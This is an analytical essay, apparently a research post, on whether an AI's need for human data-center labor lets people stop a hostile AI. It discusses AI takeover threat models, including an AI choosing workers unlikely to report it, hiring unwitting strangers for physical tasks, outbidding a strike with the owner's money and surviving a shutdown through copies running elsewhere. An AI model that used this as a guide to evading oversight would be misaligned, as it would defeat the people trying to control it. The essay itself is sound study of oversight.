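Cotra also thinks that killing everyone would require self-sufficient AI, but she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same distinction, arguing that an AI needs robots to run the world only if it wants to rule without humans rather than over them. Dictators depend on farmers and power plant workers, but that dependence has often failed to restrain them.

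How many people an AI needs still matters, as Cotra argued in her debate with Lee, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI needs n people who all understand what they are helping with, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret, the chance that it stays secret is 61 percent with 50 people, but only one in 23,000 with 1,000 people. With millions, secrecy would be practically impossible.

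Real workers aren't a random sample, and an AI that needed only 50 could look for those least likely to object. The formula also counts only people who understand the situation, so an AI could depend on a very large workforce and still face few people with a reason to object. If 1,000 people did the work but only 20 knew what it was for, the chance that nobody reported it would rise to 82 percent.

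Lee doubts that the number will fall to thousands. He told Cotra that even if robots do 99 percent of most jobs, somebody has to be there for the rest, for example at one particular mine in Chile (Cotra and Lee). If workers were spread across the world, it would be harder for an AI to control them all, but also harder for them to organize.

A different reply comes from *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop building ever more powerful AI. The essay, which gives one author's view and not necessarily MIRI's, argues that people will willingly hand over infrastructure because AI runs it better. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. The essay also imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. The firm that lets its AI trade unchecked makes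 far more money than the firm where people check every trade, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

Data center operators have been more cautious than this about letting AI control equipment. But most of those surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues would let it rank alarms, and many repairs begin with an alarm.

Shutting down the servers may not be enough to stop hostile AI systems. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would make things harder for them, but he expects them to find human allies and other ways to protect themselves.

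| Source | Would an AI doom itself by killing everyone? | Does its need for labor let people stop it? | Does that need slow AI down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes, for now | Not claimed | Not discussed |
| Lee | Yes, for now | Yes, if people keep AI out of key infrastructure | Yes |
| Cotra | Yes, until AI is self-sufficient | Not reliably | Not for long once AI is capable enough |
| MIRI | Not discussed | No, people will hand over control | Not discussed |
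| Cold Takes | Not discussed | Not reliably | Not discussed |

These writers disagree most about whether people would use their leverage. To use it, a worker would first need a reason to think a particular job differed from the one before.

### One repair ticket

Suppose that a GPU at the example site fails permanently at 2 a.m. The details vary between companies, but the repair could go like this:

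| Step | Who or what does it | What a person sees | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault and move the work to a spare server | Software | Nothing, or an alarm | Nobody is involved |
| Identify the failed part and open a ticket | Software, or an engineer in hard cases | Error logs and test results | Delay the ticket |
| Assign the ticket | Software or a shift manager | Part, location and priority | Delay the repair until someone else assigns it |
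| Hand out a new GPU | Storeroom staff or the technician | A part number | Delay the repair |
| Replace the GPU | A technician | The server and the part | Send the ticket to another technician |
| Test the server and return it to work | Software | A closed ticket | Nobody is involved |

A technician needs to know little more than which part to replace and where it is. Replacing a GPU is the same job whatever the server was computing, and cloud companies deliberately hide customers' work from most of their own staff.

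A worker's refusal might also go unnoticed. Many network repairs take several tickets, so a technician who quietly left a bad cable in place would produce the same record as one who had reseated it without success.

Contractors may know even less. Colocation companies sell a service called "remote hands", in which on-site technicians carry out physical tasks for customers elsewhere. Equinix, one of the largest, calls its version Smart Hands. A customer can order a cable change from another continent, and the technician usually has no way to tell whether a person or a program wrote the request. Other people can still stop the work, because somebody has to give the customer an account, admit any outside specialist to the building and send a bill.

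An owner could have a person review each repair ticket. At ten minutes per ticket, 17 repairs a day would take about three hours and 48 would take eight. The reviewer would cost little compared with the billions of dollars' worth of hardware at the site, so the competitive pressure that MIRI describes wouldn't rule this out. But the reviewer would see a dead GPU and a correct request to replace it whether a company or a rogue AI was using the hardware, because GPUs fail in the same ways in both cases.

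Human control is more likely to come from the people who approve new customers, large purchases and the use of thousands of GPUs at once than from the workers who build and maintain data centers, because the people approving these requests have at least some information about who wants the computers and what for. But approving them is office work, which AI can take over without robots.

In the self-maintaining data center that Hong and colleagues want to build, software would schedule and monitor repairs without a ticket or a technician. People could still oversee the robots from elsewhere on the site, but they would be watching many repairs at once, and the work would continue unless someone stopped it.

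### Workers who take instructions from software

*Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) reports that Meta is developing AI tools to guide lower-skilled workers through complex tasks. Some workers at Meta worry that the company will hire fewer experienced troubleshooters and more entry-level people who follow an AI agent's instructions when a robot gets stuck. One worker, quoted in Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, said the company wanted people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up".

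These are secondhand accounts from workers with reason to fear for their jobs. Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company needed "more workers, not fewer". The workers' accounts and Brennan's statement could both be true, since a company can hire more people while requiring less skill of each.

Such a change would give workers less control over the site even if it employed just as many people. Someone following a list of steps has less reason than an experienced troubleshooter to ask why a machine failed, so they are less likely to notice that something else is wrong. They are also easier to replace. A commenter on Lee's essay points out that workers at an Amazon warehouse already pick and pack items at a machine's direction, so they might not notice if a hostile AI were choosing the orders.

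AI agents can also look for workers outside the company. RentAHuman, a website founded in 2026, lets them hire people for physical tasks. An agent can search profiles by skill and location and message someone, or post a task with a budget and wait for applications, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count.

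The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how much work AI agents order. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that 99 of them, about a third, came through channels meant for software. Even those don't prove that an AI decided to request the work, because a person can write a program that posts tasks. heise online adds that people post requests too, and that some of the tasks are nonsense, probably meant to add to the hype around AI agents.

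RentAHuman also supplies workers for its own experiments, including a laundromat managed by AI, according to Y Combinator, one of its investors. A laundromat slightly resembles a data center, since its machines break down and someone has to visit the building. But the company hasn't published how often the AI needed help from its developers.

None of these sources describes an AI agent hiring someone to repair a data center. A worker hired through the platform would need permission to enter, and repairing a GPU requires training. JURIST notes that most agents on the platform work for a company or a developer, so there is usually a human customer behind the request.

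Still, the site weakens one of Lee's arguments. In the comments on another Understanding AI article, a reply that appears to be his says an AI would be bad at persuading people to help it take over, because it starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face. That may be true of a request to betray humanity, but people do small jobs for strangers every day for pay, and most never ask what the job is for.

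### When a refusal would work

Workers can stop an AI system by refusing to work only if they know something is wrong and have the authority to stop. They must also be hard to replace, able to act together and able to afford the loss of pay. The groups described so far differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

| Workers | Could they tell that something was wrong? | Are they hard to replace? | Could they act together? | When would an existing site miss them? |
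|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair technicians | Rarely | Not for simple tasks | Yes, at one site | After months |
| Cooling and power staff | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, at one site | At the next serious fault |
| Construction workers | Sometimes | Electricians and pipefitters are | With difficulty, since a site has thousands | Not until it expands |
| Power plant and grid workers | Rarely | Yes | With difficulty | Within days or weeks |
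| Chip factory workers | Rarely | Yes | Possibly, since they work for few companies | After weeks or months |

**Knowledge** is the hardest condition to meet. Cooling and power staff have the best chance of noticing a problem, because they can see how much electricity a hall uses. If a hall that was supposed to be idle drew 20 MW, an electrician with a separate meter would notice, even if the software showed nothing unusual. But an AI that misused computers during a normal training run might not change the hall's electricity use. The workers would then probably have to rely on a warning from an engineer, an auditor or a government, and decide whether to believe it.

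Many construction and industrial companies give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. A technician can use it to keep a colleague from touching a live cable, but it doesn't normally cover concerns about what the servers are computing. A data center owner could extend it to those concerns. Otherwise, a worker who refused to work because of them might lose the job, and US labor law protects strikes over pay and working conditions more clearly than strikes over how an employer uses its computers.

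Skill doesn't always protect workers from replacement. In August 1981, about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and people who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving, although rebuilding the workforce took years. Data centers already struggle to find experienced staff, but simple repairs are easier to hand over to new workers. Meta had no trouble attracting applicants for its fiber training.

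It may also be unclear which workers are irreplaceable. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the physical work, people still do some tasks, and nobody knows how much depends on the remaining workers. The workers could find out by striking, but they would be taking a large risk.

A partial strike would do much less damage than a complete one. If a share f of the site's repair capacity remains, the share of servers still working after t days is

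S(t) = f + (1 − f) × exp(−rt)

where r is the daily failure rate, 0.00136 at the middle estimate. This assumes that the remaining technicians work no overtime and don't run out of parts.

| Repair technicians on strike | Servers working after a month | After a year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96% | 61% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Half | 98% | 80% | 69% |
| A quarter | 99% | 90% | 84% |

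If half the crew kept working, at least half the site's servers would stay running. A strike therefore requires workers to act together, though one person can give a warning. Acting together is difficult across many sites. Meta alone operates or is building 27 data centers, according to Fortune (2026). If one of them lost its staff, Meta could move much of its work to the others.

Few technicians could stop work for half a year without wages, but a union or government could afford to pay them. At $100,000 a year each, six months of pay for 100 workers would come to $5 million, about 0.14 percent of the $3.5 billion that the example site's hardware would cost at Colossus' prices. But the owner could double all 100 salaries for a year for an extra $10 million, and an AI with access to the owner's money could make the same offer.

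People could deliberately preserve some of this leverage. One commenter on Lee's essay suggests banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers keep needing people to maintain them. Another would allow repair robots only if an on-site operator controls them, with at most ten robots per operator. The first commenter replies that this rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can see how dexterous a robot is more easily than whether it has a wireless connection.

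The example site might need three to eight robots for its daily repairs, so one operator per shift would be enough under the ten-robot rule. About five employees could fill that position around the clock. They could stop nearly all robotic repairs, but five people are easy to replace or pressure, and they would know no more about what the servers are running than today's technicians do.

### Cutting the power

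If people did learn that an AI system was out of control, they would have a much faster option than a strike. Many computer rooms have an emergency switch that lets one person cut the power to the equipment, including battery power.

| | Withholding labor | Cutting power |
|---|---|---|
| People needed at one site | Most of the crew and any likely replacements | One or a few with access |
| Time until the computers stop | Months or years, or until a serious cooling or power fault | Seconds from inside the hall, or about two days if only the grid supply stops |
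| Immediate damage | Little | Interrupted work and possibly lost data |
| What would undo it | New workers or better robots | Restoring power and restarting the cooling |

The two days are how long the example site's diesel generators could run after a utility disconnected it. A site with its own gas turbines could continue until somebody closed the gas supply. Even so, a strike would take far longer than two days to have the same effect.

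MIRI doubts that people would use such a switch in time. It cites the US government's response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when officials considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honor. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI argues that shutting down AI worldwide would be far harder, because leaders would first have to agree that the threat was real.

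Shutting down one data center is a much smaller problem. Its owner can switch it off without the rest of the country agreeing, and a false alarm would interrupt computing for a few days. But an AI system may be running in many buildings, under several owners and governments, and a copy in one of them could survive a shutdown of all the others. A strike could also leave a copy running, and it requires more people to agree. In an emergency, the need for labor therefore adds little to the control people already have through the power supply.

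Workers have more control over a site once its power is off. A site with no electricity has lost all its servers at once, and its software can't hire replacement workers or reassign tickets unless a copy is running elsewhere. Restarting can require people to reset breakers, carry interlock keys and inspect cooling equipment, as the failures in London and Sydney showed. A small crew that refused to do this work could keep the site down, at least until the owner sent another crew.

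Owners have good reasons to automate these steps too, as Microsoft did with its chillers after the Sydney outage. Meta's robot trials include cutting power to equipment, according to TechRepublic. Each change shortens ordinary outages but also leaves fewer steps where a person has to agree before the computers come back on.

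## How long the dependence may last

Physical work gives people some control over AI systems only as long as the systems need it. Cotra thinks this need will probably end within ten years. Lee's best guess is fifty years, and he thinks it might never end.

Both forecasts are for self-sufficient AI, which could survive and keep multiplying after every human had died. A site that ran for two years on spare servers wouldn't meet Cotra's definition, because it would eventually run out of them. An AI that knew how to do all the work wouldn't meet it either if it had no robots in place to do that work, for example if people still maintained the power plants.

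### Five years, fifty years or never

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10 to 20% never |
| Kokotajlo | A robot economy | Months after superintelligence |
| Binder | A fully automated economy | Output doubles about once a year, after a build-up of several years |

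Cotra and Lee made their forecasts in 2026. The other two forecasts depend on AI first reaching a certain level of capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez in September 2025 that his median date for AI reaching that level was 2029. The word "months" comes from the summary of the interview, not from Kokotajlo. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant maker Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen once AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but he gives no date for this.

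Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how fast companies adopt something that works. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she thinks they could buy or replace slow suppliers.

Lee's counterexample is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on sidewalks. He visited it six years before the debate and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot. Its robots needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back (Cotra and Lee). Profit margins are a smaller obstacle at AI data centers, where an hour of lost computing costs far more than a late delivery.

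### Six milestones

Cotra describes the steps toward self-sufficiency in another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much an industry's output would fall if nobody worked in it. She says it would fall by 100 percent in every major industry today, because machines such as tractors can't do the work by themselves.

Cotra calls the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people "adequacy". At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner already only slows the computer down. She applies these stages to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones.

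She thinks adequacy in research is very close and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn mining or electrical work from far less data than today's systems need. After that, automating production would mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Adequacy in production is roughly the same as self-sufficient AI.

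A data center is hard to rate on this scale. The tractor stops when the driver gets off, but the example site would still have 96 percent of its servers working after a month without repairs. A test would have to outlast the site's spare parts to show whether machines were adequate at running it.

### Good hands, slow learners

Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, especially the hands, because a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just the right force.

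Remote control helps to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its intelligence. When a person operates the robot, most of what it still can't do is due to its body or its controls. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate with them. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people steering it. This evidence favors Cotra's view, at least for work that doesn't depend on delicate touch. A data center owner could test this directly by having a technician use a remotely operated robot to replace a GPU in a liquid-cooled rack.

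The best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity but not human sensitivity, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, notes that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. A spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot claims to sell the first hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, and to have made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds (City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026)). Fine touch probably matters less in a data center than in a kitchen. Microsoft's robot reinserted connectors into a switch by measuring how hard they pushed back, and cameras can find dirt on a fiber better than fingers can.

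There is plenty of evidence that the AI controlling robots is weak. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence had completed ten of them, much sooner than Holson expected. But its robot succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. It needed 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to learn to turn one sock inside out. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, and more than seven months later Understanding AI found no announced solutions.

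Long jobs are even harder for robots. Physical Intelligence's latest model can store at most 15 minutes of what it has done, while the staffing estimate for the example site allows two hours per repair. Some robotics companies expect general-purpose AI to take over the planning. OpenAI's Astra model wasn't designed for robots, but it learned on its own to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after someone connected it to a robot arm and a camera. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has an obvious interest in making this prediction, but it will be easy to check.

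### Two months of work in eleven

Lee's second objection is that a robot prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Even a very intelligent robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out every week.

The companies' own tests show some progress.

| Robot | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | Loading metal parts at a BMW plant, 11 months | Over 1,250 running hours, 99% accuracy, trouble with the forearm |
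| Figure 03 | Walking on a treadmill, 13 days | 679 km |
| Figure 03, several robots | Sorting parcels in shifts, about 200 hours | Almost 250,000 parcels |
| AgiBot, several robots | Inspecting and moving parts in a factory, 6 days | Over 64 hours, over 60,000 tasks, 99.99% success |
| Xiaomi | Supplying nuts on a car assembly line | 90.2% success in March 2026, 98% in July |

BGR's *Humanoid AI Robot Retired After Working On Over 30,000 BMW X3 Cars* reports that a group of Figure's robots took 11 months to work 1,250 hours at BMW. One machine running around the clock would reach that total in 52 days. The robots' forearms overheated because the parts inside were tightly packed and constantly moving, so Figure redesigned the electronics for its next model.

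Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες* reports the treadmill and parcel results. The walking robot covered about 560 km in the first nine days but only 119 km in the last four, about half the earlier daily average. It may have walked more slowly or stopped for a while. Walking on a treadmill also puts little strain on the hands and forearms, which gave trouble at BMW.

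AgiBot's result, reported in Lebanon 24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*, implies about six failures in 64 hours. Improvement was fastest in the Xiaomi test, where failures fell almost fivefold in four months. People succeed about 99 percent of the time at the same station. On two newer tasks, Xiaomi's robot succeeded 90 percent of the time. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) notes, however, that nobody outside the company knows how often a person had to step in or how often the robot needed servicing.

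Prices have fallen faster than reliability has risen. The average humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree cost 593,400 yuan in 2023 and 166,400 yuan two years later, a drop of 72 percent. Its child-sized G1 sells for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked day and night:

30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours

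This leaves out most of the cost. McKinsey's Ani Kelkar estimates that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots today, with the rest going to safety systems and installation (Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). At that ratio, the $30,000 robot would cost $150,000. It might also be slow. The Chinese company UBTech says its Walker S2 reaches 30 to 50 percent of a worker's productivity, and someone has to swap its hands between tasks, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. At 40 percent, the robot would take

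150,000 / (0.4 × 30) = 12,500 hours

to pay for itself, or 17 months without a break. That is ten times as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW. Humanoids may need less safety equipment than heavy industrial arms, which would shorten the payback. Even so, the calculation supports Lee's view that durability matters more than the purchase price. A data center owner might still buy the robots to get faster repairs.

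### Do humanoids have to come first?

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of most jobs with cheaper, specialized machines and to hire people for the rest. He thinks only a robot that can replace a whole worker would eventually take over that remaining work, so he would see rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots as an early sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra agrees that humanoids are special but would also count any other machine that takes over part of AI production as a sign.

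By the numbers alone, Lee's warning sign has already appeared. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates output and growth for five kinds of robots.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
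| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid robot shipments have continued at nearly the same pace since. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the year. Another 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

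But few of these robots do the kind of work Lee has in mind. More than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, data collection or research. Manufacturing took 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, and warehouses 5 percent. Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Denain and Rivière trust the growth rate for four-legged robots more, because customers buy those for inspection and security work. A better version of Lee's test would count only humanoids in repeat orders from industrial customers.

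### How fast robots could multiply

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière examine the same step in a scenario where demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, assuming that ordinary people still run the factories.

A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The Chinese figure matters more for now, because Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The current world supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the number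 made in 2025.

Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million at the end of 2033, six years after demand took off. If it reached 3 million a year and doubled every two years, reaching the same total would take ten years. Lee's range therefore begins at about the point when the slower case reaches 100 million.

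However, an AI system might need fewer than 100 million robots. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilization of reasonable size. Factories could build that many by the early 2030s in either case, though the robots might not be good enough.

Kokotajlo's scenario is much faster. He expects superintelligent systems to learn to control robots very quickly, which would make robot production the main bottleneck. The systems' owners would buy car factories and convert them to make robots. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric cars. A few months might therefore be enough to start making robots in large numbers, but hardly enough to build a whole robot economy.

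Kokotajlo illustrates how fast such an economy might eventually grow with the examples of grass, which doubles in a few weeks, and algae, which double in a few hours. These examples show only that physics allows such growth. The economy would also have to make computer chips, which take about three months each with today's methods.

Binder's estimate assumes no superintelligence or new technology. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, its output could double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

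Kokotajlo and Binder both expect the build-up to begin with more human labor. Kokotajlo imagines companies paying millions of people to work in special economic zones, with AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. Binder thinks factories might hire more people during the boom. AI's dependence on workers could therefore grow for a few years before disappearing, and a shortage of electricians would matter most during those years.

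Progress in robotics might also be a poor guide to how long the dependence will last. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines could take decades to develop. He says that airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

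### The last repair of the week

Even with fast growth in robots, Lee's point about the last 1 percent of each job still applies. He compares the problem to self-driving cars. Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

Binder has a good answer to the claim that the last few tasks that people must do would hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But this wouldn't make AI self-sufficient, because an economy 20 times as large would still stop without those workers.

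The example site shows how much the last few percent would matter at a single data center. At the middle estimate, it needs 17 hand repairs a day. If robots complete a share a of them and nobody does the rest, the share of servers lost after a year is

1 − exp(−(1 − a) × 0.00136 × 365)

| Share of repairs done by robots | Repairs left for people | Servers lost if nobody does them for a year | Same, at 48 repairs a day |
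|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 a day | 39% | 75% |
| 90% | 12 a week | 5% | 13% |
| 95% | 6 a week | 2.5% | 7% |
| 99% | 1 every 6 days | 0.5% | 1.4% |

If robots completed 99 percent of server repairs, a technician who came once every three months would find about 15 dead servers, which the site could easily do without. Robots therefore don't have to be anywhere near perfect to make people unnecessary for server repairs for years at a time.

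### Who repairs the robots

The table assumes that the robots themselves keep working. At the earlier assumption of four hours per repair, the site needs 68 robot-hours a day, or three robots. Let M be the average number of hours a robot works before it breaks down. People then have to do

17 × (1 − a) + 68 × a / M

jobs a day, counting both servers and robots. The next table assumes that robots do 99 percent of server repairs and that the site owns eight of them, so five are spares. The last two columns show what happens if people stop repairing anything.

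| Hours between robot failures | Jobs left for people | The eight robots last | Servers working after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 a week | 12 days | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 a week | 4 months | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 a week | Over 3 years | 99.5% |

With fragile robots, the site would end up with about as many working servers as if it had bought no robots. Press accounts of the Figure and AgiBot tests give running hours but not the average time between failures, so it isn't clear which row describes today's machines. The treadmill test lasted 312 hours at most.

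An owner could get around the problem by buying more robots. If each lasted 1,000 hours, 25 would be enough for a year. At $150,000 each, they would cost less than $4 million, about 0.1 percent of the price of the site's computing hardware. If the robots could repair each other and fixed 90 percent of their breakdowns, the fleet would last about ten times as long. Eight robots with 1,000 hours between failures could then keep working for more than three years. They would also need a stock of spare parts for themselves and the servers.

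Repairing servers does not prevent cooling or power failures. In the earlier example of a hall with three spare chillers, there was a 28 percent chance that too few chillers would still work after a year without chiller repairs, no matter how well robots replaced GPUs. A tripped lockout device on a main breaker could stop more servers in a second than unfinished server repairs would in decades.

Electricians and cooling mechanics, rather than the technicians who replace GPUs, will probably be the last people a site needs. The hardest electrical and cooling jobs come up rarely, differ from one another and often involve heavy equipment, so they are poorly suited to robots trained on thousands of repetitions. Owners can reduce the need for these workers without waiting for robots that can do their jobs, by installing more spare chillers, motorized breakers and remote resets, all of which already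 exist. An existing site could therefore run for a long time without people well before AI is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

### Measurements to watch

Cotra would like to see graphs of improvement in robot hands and of humanoid production. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for a few years, she would push back her forecast for robots. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. For data centers, five other measurements would be more direct. The table gives the closest published figure for each, mostly from companies and studies described earlier.

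| Measurement | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| Hours of hands-on work per megawatt per year | 0.2 to 1.6 jobs per megawatt, or about 400 to 3,200 paid hours |
| Share of repair tickets closed without a person | Google's software diagnosed 93.9% of cases on H100 servers, but technicians made the repairs |
| Longest run without a site visit | Two years, for Microsoft's underwater servers |
| Share of robot breakdowns that robots repair | No percentage, but Microsoft's team said in 2024 that its robots couldn't yet repair each other |
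| People a site can't do without | Three qualified staff on Microsoft's night shift in Sydney, which was too few on the night |

Only Microsoft's two-year underwater test measured exactly the quantity in this row, though not with AI servers. The other figures are substitutes. Paid hours, for instance, include guards' and managers' hours and time spent waiting for something to break. At two hours per repair, the example site's 17 daily repairs take only 83 hours per megawatt per year, and routine cooling visits add about 64.

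Improvements in some of these numbers could be misleading. Software can close thousands of tickets by restarting servers, so the second measurement should include only faults that required physical work on the hardware. A long run without visits means little unless the operator also reports how much of the site was still working at the end.

The number of indispensable people is the hardest to measure, because job counts don't show which workers a site could run without. An operator could find out by keeping the crew on call outside the building for a month and recording each time they had to go in and why. Repeating this every year would show whether the number was falling. Cotra wants the same count for everything AI depends on, from mines to power plants.
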